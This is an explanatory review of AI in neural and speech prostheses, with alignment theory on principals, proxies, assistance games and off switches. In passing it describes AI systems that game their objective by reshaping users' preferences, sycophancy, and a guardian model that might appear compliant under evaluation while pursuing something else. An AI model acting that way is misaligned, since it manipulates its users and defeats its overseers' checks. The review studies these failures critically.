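# Safety of AI in Neural and Cognitive Prostheses

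## How AI comes between a person and their own speech, senses and mood

A neural prosthesis is a device that replaces or supports a function of the nervous system by recording from it, stimulating it, or both. A cognitive prosthesis is a tool that takes over part of a mental task, such as finding words, without needing contact with the nervous system. People who cannot speak have spelled out messages on letter boards for decades, and surgeons have implanted electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease since the 1990s. Newer systems place software, some of it trained on data, between a person and what that person says, hears or feels. This software raises the usual questions about medical devices, such as whether they fail or injure. It also raises questions more familiar from AI research about whether the system acts as its user would want and how the user could tell if it did not.

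Deep brain stimulation (DBS) treats Parkinson's disease, a progressive disorder that causes slowness, stiffness and tremor. A battery-powered unit in the chest sends electrical pulses through wires to electrodes deep in the brain. Older versions deliver the same pulses day and night. Adaptive DBS senses the brain's electrical rhythms and adjusts the strength of the pulses to match, without the patient pressing a button. A patient may get less current while asleep than when his tablets wear off at noon. In *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's* (Hannon, 2026), Helen Bronte-Stewart, the neurologist who led the work, describes it as a pacemaker for the brain.

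A deaf woman with a cochlear implant is in a busy restaurant. The processor behind her ear classifies the scene as speech in noise, turns down the sounds it identifies as noise, and sends the rest to her auditory nerve as electrical pulses. She hears her friend across the table but hears less of the waiter behind her.

Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and he can no longer speak intelligibly. He writes in Harrell and Card, *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, that each morning his wife starts the computers and plugs cables into the connectors on his head. He does about five minutes of calibration exercises, and then he can talk. His brain-computer interface (BCI) turns the brain activity of attempted speech into text, and a synthetic version of his old voice reads it aloud. He works part time and reads books to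 his daughter. He wrote his share of the article with the device.

In the last case, which involves no surgery, a woman who cannot speak selects letters on a screen by looking at them. After two or three letters, the software suggests whole words and she picks one. When the sentence is ready, the machine says it aloud. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* (Jones and Hill, 2026) reviews such speech-generating devices along with other aids for people who have lost the ability to articulate words. Stephen Hawking used one for 30 years and came to regard its synthesised voice as his own.

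### The common loop

All four devices repeat the same steps: measure something, infer what it means, act on the inference, and measure again.

| Device | Measures | Infers | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive brain stimulator | Electrical rhythms near the electrode | Whether the brain needs more or less current | Raises or lowers the current |
| Cochlear implant | Sound at the microphone | Which part of the sound is speech | Stimulates the auditory nerve |
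| Speech BCI | Brain activity during attempted speech | The intended sentence | Displays and speaks it |
| Predictive text | The letters and words so far | The likely next words | Offers them for selection |

They differ most in how the cycle returns to the first step. A stimulator's pulses change the rhythm that its electrodes pick up next, which makes it a fully closed loop that can run for weeks with no person approving any step. With the other three, the cycle mostly runs through the user. Harrell reads the sentence on his screen and corrects it or leaves it as it is, and the woman in the restaurant leans forward or changes the setting.

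Learned models, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data, sit mainly at the inference step, and some devices contain far more of them than others. Predictive text is little more than a language model. A speech BCI has at least two learned models: a decoder that maps brain signals to likely speech sounds, and a language model that turns those sounds into a sentence. The adaptive stimulators available to patients today are automatic but use simpler rules. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes current controllers that compare a brain rhythm with one or two preset thresholds. *From Neural Sensing to Stimulation* (Ruiz-Mateos Serrano, Troughton and colleagues, 2025) finds that real-time use of more advanced controllers in humans remains rare because the computing load is too high. These findings do not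 support the claim in *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay hosted by MIT, that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is part of the dominant approach to adaptive stimulation. Adaptive stimulators still belong with the other devices because a fixed rule can also follow the wrong signal.

### Reading, writing, and neither

*Superintelligence, Superintimate* divides BCIs into systems that read from the brain, systems that write to it, and a newer class that does both. The division works for neural prostheses generally. A speech BCI reads, a cochlear implant writes by picking up sound and sending signals to the auditory nerve, and an adaptive stimulator does both. Predictive text falls outside the division because it neither reads from the brain nor writes to it.

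A reading device can output words the person didn't intend, but the person can still notice and object. A writing device stimulates the brain the person uses to judge it, so if it lifts a patient's mood, that mood also shapes the patient's opinion of the device. The essay lists mood changes and cognitive effects among the possible side effects of continuous stimulation for movement disorders. Researchers are also trying adaptive stimulation for depression, which Koeglsperger and colleagues would class as exploratory.

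Words that a person reads on a screen can affect what they go on to say, though, so direct contact with the nervous system is a poor measure of influence. The essay argues that a decoder reading the motor cortex, the region that issues commands to the muscles, is "merely restoring a broken wire between intention and action". This is a fair description of the decoder alone, but it is much less accurate once software that processes the decoder's output starts choosing words.

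### Four terms

That downstream software is an assistance layer, meaning AI applied to a raw signal or a decoder's output to complete, correct, smooth or select from it. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes the researchers made to Harrell's system over almost two years, several of them to this layer. On day 361 after the surgery, they began giving the language model his recent sentences to help it select the candidate sentence that best fitted the context. From day 462, he could replace a wrong word by picking from a list of words that suited the context. On day 484, they added a filter for bad language. Harrell told the researchers that sentences of about three words or fewer come out worse, and that the decoder works much better when it has more context.

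The principal is the person or body whose wishes and interests a system ought to serve. It can be hard to tell who that is for a particular feature. A bad-language filter on a speech prosthesis may be what a man wants before a work call, or it may express somebody else's view of how he should talk, and the sentence on the screen would look the same either way. A stimulator has more possible principals: the patient who lives with the current, the neurologist who sets its limits, the manufacturer that writes the algorithm, and the insurer that may pay for it.

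Alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour matches what its principal wants or what is good for them. Those two can conflict, and much of the theory is about what to do then. A system can be reliable but misaligned, as when a stimulator perfectly follows a program that tracks the wrong thing.

A program's proxy is the measurable quantity it optimises in place of what the user wants. No electrode can record a person's wish to walk to the shop without freezing, so adaptive stimulators mostly use the strength of the beta rhythm, brain activity at 13 to 30 cycles per second that tends to rise with slowness of movement. Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient's blog post, describes how his device cut the current to the minimum when it failed to pick up a strong enough beta signal. That level suited him asleep but left him badly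 under-treated by day. He reports slurred speech, more freezing and a few falls over several weeks, and he blames the field's reliance on beta as "the sole proxy for disease". In a note under the post, Alfonso Fasano, a neurologist and co-author of the Koeglsperger review, replies that adaptive stimulation can already detect more than beta. The post is one man's account, without recordings to check it against, but a threshold rule does behave this way when its signal drops out, even if the device uses no learned model.

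### How these devices differ from a chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter can reread the request, write their own version for comparison, and close the window, but users of neural prostheses often have no equivalent of these steps.

Users cannot see the input to these devices. Harrell cannot check what the four electrode arrays in his cortex pick up the way he could check a typed prompt, and nobody can feel their own beta rhythm.

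Comparing the output with an unassisted version is harder still, though how hard depends on the device. Harrell knows what he was trying to say and can compare it with the sentence on the screen. No one else can, which is why so much of the evidence on accuracy in his daily conversation rests on his own ratings. The cochlear implant user can perhaps switch off the noise reduction and listen again, but she can't compare either version with the sound in the room.

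Some users can stop using the AI more easily than others. Harrell writes that he "cannot fathom" his life without the interface. The man who wrote the Parkinson's post switched his implant back to continuous stimulation, which kept the treatment and removed the automatic adjustment. He also switched because the adaptive mode did not let him make the small adjustments that the older mode allowed, and every change meant a clinic appointment. Being able to turn off the assistance and keep the device is valuable, but not every design permits it. Without its language model, a speech BCI would leave its user with a string of probable speech sounds.

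Predictive text lacks the first of these features and shares part of the third. Its users see every letter they enter and can tell which words are suggestions, and they can refuse them all and spell the word out. But spelling is slow. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* puts most communication aids for people with severe speech and motor disorders at 10 to 15 words a minute, against the 120 to 150 that Jones and Hill give for ordinary speech. A person who talks at a tenth of the usual speed can still communicate with the suggestions turned off, but will lose many of the conversations in which speed matters. Users can compare a suggestion with the word they had in mind, but if they had not yet settled on one, they cannot find out afterwards what they would have written without seeing the suggestion.

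### How far each technology has come

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The manufacturer, Medtronic (2025), announced the approval in February 2025, when more than 40,000 people had received implants from the family that can run the adaptive software. In a further release, Medtronic (2025) reported that more than 1,000 patients had received the adaptive therapy by October, so uptake is still at an early stage. Koeglsperger and colleagues judge that the therapy benefits some patients but has not been shown to be clearly better than continuous stimulation. Other versions are still prototypes. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* describes a feasibility trial of an investigational device intended to improve walking, which enrolled five patients.

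Cochlear implants, on sale since the 1980s, are the oldest and most ordinary of the implants discussed here. Commercial processors have automatically classified the user's listening environment for years. Neural networks that separate one voice from background noise are newer, and much of the published evidence on them comes from the laboratory.

Speech BCIs remain in trials. *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, reports that Harrell used his for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months, and that the researchers still need to test the system in more participants. The next step is to turn brain signals into speech without first producing text. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* that a team at the University of California, Davis, had translated a 46-year-old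 man's brain signals directly into intelligible speech, and that a 58-year-old trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS had sung a musical scale.

BCIs for movement and computer control are closer to the market. In March 2026, after a trial with 32 cases, China approved an implant called NEO to help people with impaired hand movement. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) calls it the first implantable BCI of its risk class to win market approval anywhere. Medtronic had already called its stimulator the largest commercial launch of BCI technology ever, but under a broader definition of BCI that includes devices that issue no text or commands. In the United States, Neuralink said in November 2026 that the FDA had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves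 Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant is still investigational. It turns intended movements into computer commands and does not restore natural speech.

Predictive text comes with every smartphone, and the language models behind it can now suggest whole replies as easily as single words.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can work out in theory what it would mean for a stimulator or a language model to serve its user, and where a proxy is likely to diverge from what the user wants. They need measurements to tell whether a particular device has that fault. Controlled experiments come closest to isolating influence, because an experimenter can show suggestions to one group of writers and withhold them from another. However, the volunteers can usually type without help, so it is uncertain how far the results carry over to people who depend on the software.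 Clinical trials do enrol people who depend on the device, but they are small and mostly measure symptoms or accuracy, not whether the device steers its user.

Home-use logs like Harrell's run for years and record what happens when no researcher is present, but his covers only one man. Case reports and interviews are nearly the only evidence on whether users feel that the words or moods are their own, and a person can feel in control without being in control. Legal texts set out what a manufacturer must prove before selling an implant, but they mostly don't cover an ordinary phone keyboard, however much someone relies on it to speak.

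## Theory: whose wishes should the device follow?

*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (Lavazza, 2018) extends a real case to imagine a woman with severe depression whose brain stimulator adjusts itself to her mood. At a close friend's funeral, she finds that she isn't really sad and realises that she has said something out of place to the other mourners. The device had detected what looked like a worsening of her depression and counteracted it. The paper describes the device as acting "against the will" of its user, but she had agreed to a device that would prevent low moods, and it did so. Whether it failed her depends on whose wishes it should follow, and from what point in that person's life.

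### Six candidates

The obvious choice is to follow the user's present wishes. She lives with the results, and medical ethics already puts a patient's informed choice above her doctor's opinion. Lavazza adds that nobody knows enough to decide well for everyone else. For a speech BCI like Casey Harrell's, this is nearly always right, since only he knows what he was trying to say. It works less well when the device can change what its user wants. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient, X, whose self-learning implant treats her depression. After several months, the algorithm begins stimulating her brain's reward circuits. This averts a depressive episode but also makes her euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. If asked in that state whether she wanted the setting changed, X might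 well say no.

Her wishes from before the surgery don't have this problem, and informed consent already relies on them. Müller and colleagues, cited by Lavazza, defend this view by arguing that a patient can judge before surgery that relief from his illness is worth some change in his personality, but may not be able to assess the change at all afterwards. But earlier wishes can be bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences while he still approved of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot keeps following those preferences, it may go on encouraging the patterns after he would have begun to question them. A person who signs a consent form while severely depressed is in a similar position.

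Carroll and colleagues also show why it is hard to choose between a person's earlier and later wishes. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget the instruction. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, and she would end up content with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

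One option is for the device to follow what the user would want on reflection, if she were calm and well informed. This gives the most convincing answer in the funeral case, because most people would want to be able to grieve for a friend. But somebody has to work out what she would want. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that once people believe in a "true" self behind the one who is speaking, those who think they know better can use it to justify anything. Lavazza extends the warning to the idea of a "right" pattern of brain activity. Adaptive stimulators come close to that idea. The aim he describes is to classify brain activity as "healthy" or "symptomatic" and adjust the current to match, so whoever defines those categories partly decides how sad a patient may be.

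Clinicians know the disease, can compare one patient with many others, and already owe their patients legal duties. Users also need them. Lavazza considers a rule that an implant belongs to its user alone, but concedes that the user would still need physicians to implant it, keep it working and change its settings. But clinicians mostly see symptoms, and judged by her symptoms, the woman at the funeral is doing well. A neurologist also has no special knowledge of what a man wants to say to his daughter, and a patient and a clinician can want different things from the same settings.

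A carer or guardian sees the user every day. Lavazza notes that relatives and friends may help a patient recognise changes, such as impulsivity or gambling, that she can't assess alone. Some people also cannot make certain decisions, so somebody else has to make them. But a calm patient is less work to live with, which gives a carer a personal interest in the settings. A speech device that followed a carer's wishes could also leave its user unable to complain about that carer.

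The manufacturer wrote the algorithm, can compare data from all its users, and can correct a fault in every device at once. It may also have to pay for mistakes. Lavazza notes that families sued drug companies after Parkinson's patients on dopamine drugs gambled away their money, and he thinks makers of closed-loop stimulators could be liable for harmful behaviour they had not warned about. But a company's interest in a patient ends if it goes out of business. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) recount the case of an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant predicted her seizures. When the company collapsed, she had to have the implant removed, which she described as "taking away a part of me".

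Most devices will have to serve several of these people at once. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that acts for several people with different wishes. They point out that impossibility results from voting theory apply to it, and that people may have reason to mislead the robot about what they want. For example, a patient who wants slightly more current, and expects his neurologist to argue for less, might exaggerate his tremor. They also examine how much this incentive weakens when sending a false signal has some disadvantage for the sender.

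For a device that only reads from the brain, the user's present wishes have by far the best claim to be followed, and the other candidates matter mainly for safety limits. Her present approval is weaker evidence if the device writes to the circuits of mood and motivation. In that case, what she agreed to beforehand and the opinion of someone who knew her before the operation deserve more weight.

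### A machine that must find out what its user wants

Even a device with one undisputed principal has to discover what that person wants. In AI research, the standard mathematical treatment of this problem is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out for a human and a robot. It goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a value θ (theta), which stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each possible value is.
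2. Both players see the situation and act, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, the human's action, the robot's action and θ.
4. The situation changes and the next round begins.

Because the robot gains only when the human does, it has a reason to learn θ and she has a reason to teach it. In their example, a robot helps make office supplies. The human can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one item or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips. A robot with no other information would infer a clear preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her, when the mixed batch was worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which lowers the value of her own two items by only 0.02 and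 shows the robot that she has little preference. BCI users face a similar choice whenever they adapt their signals to suit the decoder. Kang, Khorasani and colleagues (2023), in *Neural computations for brain machine interface applications*, describe user and machine as two learners who adjust to each other.

The same framework gives a machine a reason to accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give a robot three options: act at once, announce its plan and let the human stop it, or switch itself off. Suppose a stimulator could increase its current, with a 60% chance that the increase is worth +10 to the patient and a 40% chance that it is worth −10 (the numbers are invented for illustration). Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine announces its plan and waits, a patient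 who knows her own interests will allow a good increase and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Because the machine's only goal is her benefit, it does better by 4 when she can stop it than when it acts at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never the worse option if the human chooses rationally, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain, and shrinks as the human makes more mistakes. In the example, a patient who chooses wrongly with probability p makes waiting worth 6 − 10p, so the machine should stop deferring to her once she is wrong more than 40% of the time. They illustrate this with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not give the child a big red off switch. They add that the argument "clearly would not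 apply to an adult with a physical disability". That is right about the person's judgement, but a misread command has the same effect in the mathematics as a bad choice. If the machine could not tell the two apart, a man whose decoder garbles his instructions would look unreliable, and the machine would have less reason to obey him.

A machine can also be too confident for its user to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. The robot reads each move literally, as if the person were working alone. At one stage, the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. Placing hers at the side should therefore only double the odds the robot gives her shape. A robot that was 70% sure of the wrong shape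 is still about 54% sure of it, and completes it. If its initial confidence exceeds two-thirds, she cannot stop it. Their remedy is a robot that assumes she chooses her moves partly to inform it.

Speech BCIs have a similar weakness. They combine the user's signal with a language prior, which is a language model's estimate of which words are likely without that signal. The prior could be strong enough to overrule a single clear attempt at an unusual word. Unlike the builder in the game, though, the speaker can try again or spell the word out.

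For years researchers could solve only small assistance games, with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the method to an environment with roughly 10^400 possible goals. For neural prostheses, the harder problem is the definition of the game. It assumes that what the person wants, θ, is "static" and that the person's actions are evidence of it. A stimulator can violate the first assumption by changing what the person wants, or the second by changing whether they act on their wishes without changing those wishes.

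Suppose that the extra current in the earlier example lifts the patient's mood so much that she approves of it whether it helps or harms her. Waiting for her verdict is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting without asking. The off switch still works, but she never presses it, so the machine learns nothing from her leaving it on. In the game, she judges the plan before the robot carries it out, but someone with an implant may be judging it after weeks of stimulation. A machine that treated her approval as proof of benefit would even have an incentive to produce that approval. Devices that only read from the brain can also make it harder to tell what the user wants. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) points out that when user and machine share control, it becomes hard to separate what each contributed, so software that completes sentences may learn its user's habits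 from words it chose itself.

More recent theory partly closes this gap. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ change from round to round. Over many rounds, its algorithms earn the human and assistant at least about 63% of the reward of the best fixed joint strategy. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share. But the 63% guarantee requires the whole sequence of wishes to be fixed before the game starts. If wishes can depend on earlier rounds, as they can when a device alters mood, the paper proves that there are "fundamental limitations" to learning to assist well.

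*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a method that trains an assistant to increase the influence people's actions have on their surroundings, without trying to guess what they want. This suits a robotic arm or a speech BCI, whose purpose is to let someone do more. But the method gives little guidance about patient X, who might do a great deal while euphoric and regret it later.

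### Tool, part of the person, or separate agent

The assistance game assumes that the human and the machine are two players. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true of a person and their implant, and the answer affects the person's rights over their own mind. Lavazza defines mental integrity as a person's mastery of their mental states and brain data, so that nobody can read, spread or alter them without consent in order to condition that person. People normally hold a right to mental integrity against others, like the right against assault, so Tesink and colleagues ask whether a closed-loop device counts as somebody else. They work through the possibilities using the case of patient X, who agreed to a treatment resembling her earlier antidepressants but received something closer to a drug high.

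| If the device is | Who could infringe X's right | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Her doctor or the designer | Neither of them chose the new stimulation pattern |
| A separate agent | The device | It may be unable to bear responsibility |
| Part of X | Nobody | The euphoria counts like a memory that comes to mind unbidden |
| A hybrid, sometimes joined with X and sometimes separate | The device, when it acts separately | It is hard to tell when that is |

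Tesink and colleagues doubt that the tool view is enough. They argue that a designer's control over a self-learning algorithm weakens with every new piece of data, and that the doctor may learn what the device did only afterwards. They also argue that X's consent to a device that adapts was not consent to everything it might do. They compare her case to one in which a surgeon has permission to remove an ovarian cyst, notices spots that might indicate a disease that is not life-threatening, and performs a second procedure without asking.

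They treat the device as an agent by assuming a "minimal" kind of agency, which requires only that a system act without direct control, interact with its surroundings and adapt. They acknowledge that many philosophers also require consciousness for moral agency. Even by the lower standard, the argument applies mostly to future devices, because today's approved stimulators follow preset rules.

The case for seeing the device as part of the person depends on how much of her mental life it helps produce. If stimulation contributes to many of her intentions, there may be no clear boundary between her agency and the machine's. Her feelings about the device don't decide the question. Tesink and colleagues distinguish the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action, from the capacity to act. A Parkinson's patient, for example, may move better with a stimulator and still feel alienated from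 it.

This view awkwardly implies that a person's right against a device weakens as the device becomes more integrated into her thinking, although the euphoria harms X equally either way. Tesink and colleagues recognize the risk of protecting people too little, and suggest that safeguards other than rights may have to take over in such cases. The tool view also seems stronger than they allow. A designer who can't predict which pattern an algorithm will find can still limit which circuits it may stimulate, and someone decided to release X's implant without such a limit. Tesink and colleagues object that a device cannot always wait for a doctor's approval, for instance when it has to stop a seizure, but a fixed limit requires no approval at the time.

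Lavazza proposes that the hardware of every neural prosthesis should detect and signal any unauthorised reading, alteration or spread of brain data, and be able to stop it. This would be a useful defence against intruders, because users would find it hard to tell the effects of a hacked stimulator from the side effects of treatment. It would not have helped at the funeral, where an authorised device was working as intended.

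### A device with a duty to its user

Lawyers, doctors and trustees often know things that their clients can't check, so the law makes them fiduciaries, who must act for the client's benefit and not their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose the same duty for AI that interprets brain signals. Their main concern is brain foundation models, which learn general patterns from large collections of brain recordings and then adapt to particular tasks. The user of such a system can't check whether it has interpreted her signals correctly, and it may act within milliseconds, too fast for her to step in.

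They list three duties. Loyalty means never putting profit or a third party's interests above the user's welfare, and telling her anything that might affect how well the system serves her. Care means designing, testing and monitoring the system competently, and actively supporting her ability to make informed decisions. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with her informed consent.

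A "guardian model" inside the device would enforce these duties. One model decodes the brain signals and proposes an action or a transfer of data. The guardian, a separate model, compares each proposal with a written set of fiduciary rules and blocks or redirects any that break them. Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated situations, and it would also learn by observing how human professionals handle sensitive information. It would therefore learn what experts think is good for users, which again raises Berlin's worry about people who claim to know someone's true interests.

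Their most specific rule concerns signals that come before awareness. They imagine a paralysed person who controls a robotic arm. The system detects her conscious intention to reach, and also earlier activity in her brain's movement-planning areas, before she is aware of that intention. A system built only for speed might move the arm on the earlier signal. Under the guardian's rule, the early signal may make the arm more responsive, but the arm must not move until the conscious intention appears. The system would also check periodically that its early readings match what she then chooses to do, and recalibrate in favour of her conscious signals if they do not.

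The rule is sensible for an arm, but it requires a reliable way to recognise a conscious intention in a recording, and any delay is a burden for someone who already moves slowly. It can't apply as written to adaptive brain stimulation. Nobody consciously produces a beta rhythm, so every automatic adjustment relies on a signal outside the user's awareness. A stimulator would need a different rule, such as a limit on how far it may depart from settings the patient has tried and approved.

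Bhattacharjee and colleagues' draft law places the fiduciary duty on the company, although they often write as though the AI were the fiduciary. Software cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so it is hard to see how it could owe a legal duty. The draft would make any business that collects or processes neural data a "Fiduciary Data Controller", with the three duties and an obligation to explain substantial decisions made by its AI. The guardian would then be a means for the company to meet its duties. The company would owe the duty of loyalty even though it has the clearest commercial conflict of interest. Fiduciary law already applies to people with such conflicts, including lawyers who charge their clients fees, but it depends on someone being able to discover a breach.

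The guardian itself needs checking, so they propose five layers of oversight: technical, institutional, legal, corporate and international. Independent review boards would evaluate devices regularly, standard tests would measure compliance, and continuous monitoring would look for gradual drift. In one of their examples, a sensor degrades with age and the model fills in the missing signal to keep performance up, until at some point it is inventing intentions rather than recovering them. They admit that a guardian might learn to appear compliant during evaluation and pursue something else in use, and that a company under financial pressure could modify it.

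Another weakness would remain even with more oversight boards. If the guardian evaluates proposed actions using the first model's interpretation of brain activity, it will repeat that model's mistakes. A sentence that the user never intended can satisfy every rule about loyalty and privacy. The guardian is also still a design, and no trial has shown how often it would catch a harmful action or block a harmless one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an implant has little computing power to spare for a second model.

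Loyalty and care conflict when a user wants something that seems bad for her. Their example is a woman who wants to share her brain data with a recipient the system rates as untrustworthy. They reject a flat refusal as paternalistic and recommend that the system warn her and suggest a less invasive option. If it detects confusion or outside pressure, it should pause, explain, and go ahead once she shows she understands. She should also be able to override it.

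This works for decisions that can wait, such as sharing data, but it helps much less with a stimulator that adjusts itself continuously. It also assumes that the device has left the user's judgement intact. Patient X, while euphoric, might understand every warning and still dismiss it. At the funeral, preventing a relapse would protect the woman's health but keep her from mourning as she wishes, and the device had no obvious moment to ask her. She and her psychiatrist could have agreed beforehand that she may switch from automatic adjustment to constant stimulation for a day or two, with a limit on how long the switch lasts. Even then, she would have to recognise that the device was the reason she felt no grief.

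## Theory: how a device can optimise the wrong thing, and how manipulation could be detected

The woman at the funeral discovered what her stimulator was doing because she expected to feel sad and didn't. Slower changes are harder to notice. For example, the woman who types with her eyes might have software that learns from the suggestions she accepts. Short, agreeable phrases are quick to pick while people wait for her, so she would pick them often and the software would offer more of them. After six months, every measure the manufacturer tracks could have improved, including her words per minute and how often she makes corrections, even though she had almost stopped disagreeing with anyone.

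### Neuroadaptive overfitting

Aarthy Nagarajan, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, calls this kind of failure neuroadaptive overfitting. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* defines it as a closed-loop condition in which assistance increasingly adapts to short-term signs of success, such as low effort or quick acceptance, while the user's longer-term goals suffer. The concept draws on ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits limited or misleading data too closely, and on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots trained on human ratings to please people at the expense of the truth.

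The condition consists of two inequalities:

ΔP_proximal(a) > 0 while ΔG_durable(a) < 0

Here a is the assistance as it adapts, P is a short-term measure of performance, and G is a goal that the user or clinician specified beforehand. Suppose the typist's speed rises from 12 to 16 words a minute, while the share of her sentences that say what she meant falls from 90% to 75% (hypothetical figures). P has gone up and G has gone down, so her software meets the condition. She may still be better off, because if her sentences stay about the same length, she now produces 12 words a minute in sentences that say what she meant (16 × 0.75), up from 10.8 (12 × 0.9). Nagarajan accepts that some users will deliberately choose speed over fine control, so the inequalities can reveal a trade-off without showing that it is bad.

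The definition also requires the assistance to change over repeated use, in response to the person's signals or behaviour. Software that pushed the same agreeable phrases from the first day would count as over-assistance. Decoder error occurs before the assistance layer, as when a speech BCI mistakes one sound for another and passes on bad input. Automation bias is a fault in the user, who trusts a machine too readily. A manufacturer can turn down a fixed setting that is too strong or retrain a poor decoder, but adaptive software will drift back towards agreeable phrases unless somebody changes what it learns from.

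This definition mostly excludes the adaptive stimulators now on sale, because they follow preset thresholds. The device that cut a man's current when it lost his beta signal relied on a bad proxy, but it wasn't learning to exploit it. Casey Harrell's speech BCI comes closer to meeting the definition, because its language model helps produce his sentences and then uses them to help select what comes next. Only measurement could show whether any of his meaning is lost as a result.

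The problem may be easiest to see in rehabilitation. A robot that helps a patient move her arm can learn to prevent her mistakes, and she will then complete more exercises with less effort. But people relearn movement partly through effort and mistakes, so she may end up moving less well on her own. Her therapist can check this by watching her reach for a cup without the robot. When a device helps a patient communicate, it is much harder to check whether a sentence was fully her own.

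### The Slow-Fast gate

Nagarajan proposes a supervisory program, an "assistance gate", that decides how much help to give at each moment:

m_t = π(E_t, U_t, S_t, F_t, G_t)

The rule π uses five inputs to choose a mode m at time t: the decoder's evidence (E), the uncertainty (U), the stakes (S), the user's state, such as fatigue (F), and the goals that the user or clinician has set (G). The mode is fast, guarded or slow. In fast mode, which suits clear signals and low stakes, the software can finish "good morning" by itself. In guarded mode, it might show several ranked alternatives or how confident it is. In slow mode, which would suit a sentence about stopping treatment, it asks for confirmation, does nothing, or hands control back to the user.

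The Slow-Fast BCI paper proposes a framework but reports no experiment, gives no thresholds, and does not explain how a program would calculate the stakes of a sentence. That calculation looks difficult, and the gate, like the guardian model, would inherit the decoder's mistakes. If a decoder confidently dropped the "don't" from "don't call my son", the gate would let the request through. Confirmation also takes time, which is a particular burden for people who already speak slowly. A gate that learned from its users' reactions could even develop the fault it is supposed to prevent, because people dismiss confirmation requests when they are tired and the gate might learn to stop showing them.

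### When the device changes the wishes it serves

The gate compares performance with goals the user set at a particular time, but the device may change her afterwards. Carroll and colleagues, who described Alice's diet and Charlie's therapy chatbot, built a mathematical model of this problem. At each step, the AI's action changes both the situation and θ, which here covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same outcome can score well or badly depending on which version of the person judges it.

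Take a stimulator for depression that could run either of two programs. The scores are hypothetical and apply to each month of use.

| | By the patient's wishes before treatment | By the wishes that program A produces |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 4 | 9 |
| Program B | 7 | 7 |

A designer who goes by the patient's final wishes picks A, which scores 9 to B's 7, while one who goes by her initial wishes picks B, which scores 7 to A's 4. A compromise is to score each month by the wishes she has in that month. If her wishes take a fraction f of the treatment period to change, A averages 4f + 9(1 − f), which is more than B's 7 whenever f is below 0.4. If the change takes four months, B scores higher over half a year, when A averages about 5.7, and A scores higher over a full year, when it averages about 7.3.

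This compromise therefore favours changing the patient if the system plans far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified setting with two possible sets of preferences, one of which allows a higher average score. In their example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, but doing so makes him a believer, who awards 100 points for each one after that. From the third step onwards, the system has gained more points than it lost.

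Neither the patient's initial wishes nor her final ones are a safe standard in every case. Suppose program A produces patient X's euphoria. She would have rated it 4 beforehand, and she rates it 9 now because it has impaired her judgement. In this case, program B is clearly better. Now suppose program A cures her depression instead. Beforehand, she expected no pleasure from seeing friends or going back to work, so she rated that life 4, but once she is well she rates it 9. Holding her to her earlier wishes would deny her the recovery she came for, since a treatment for depression is supposed to change what a person wants.

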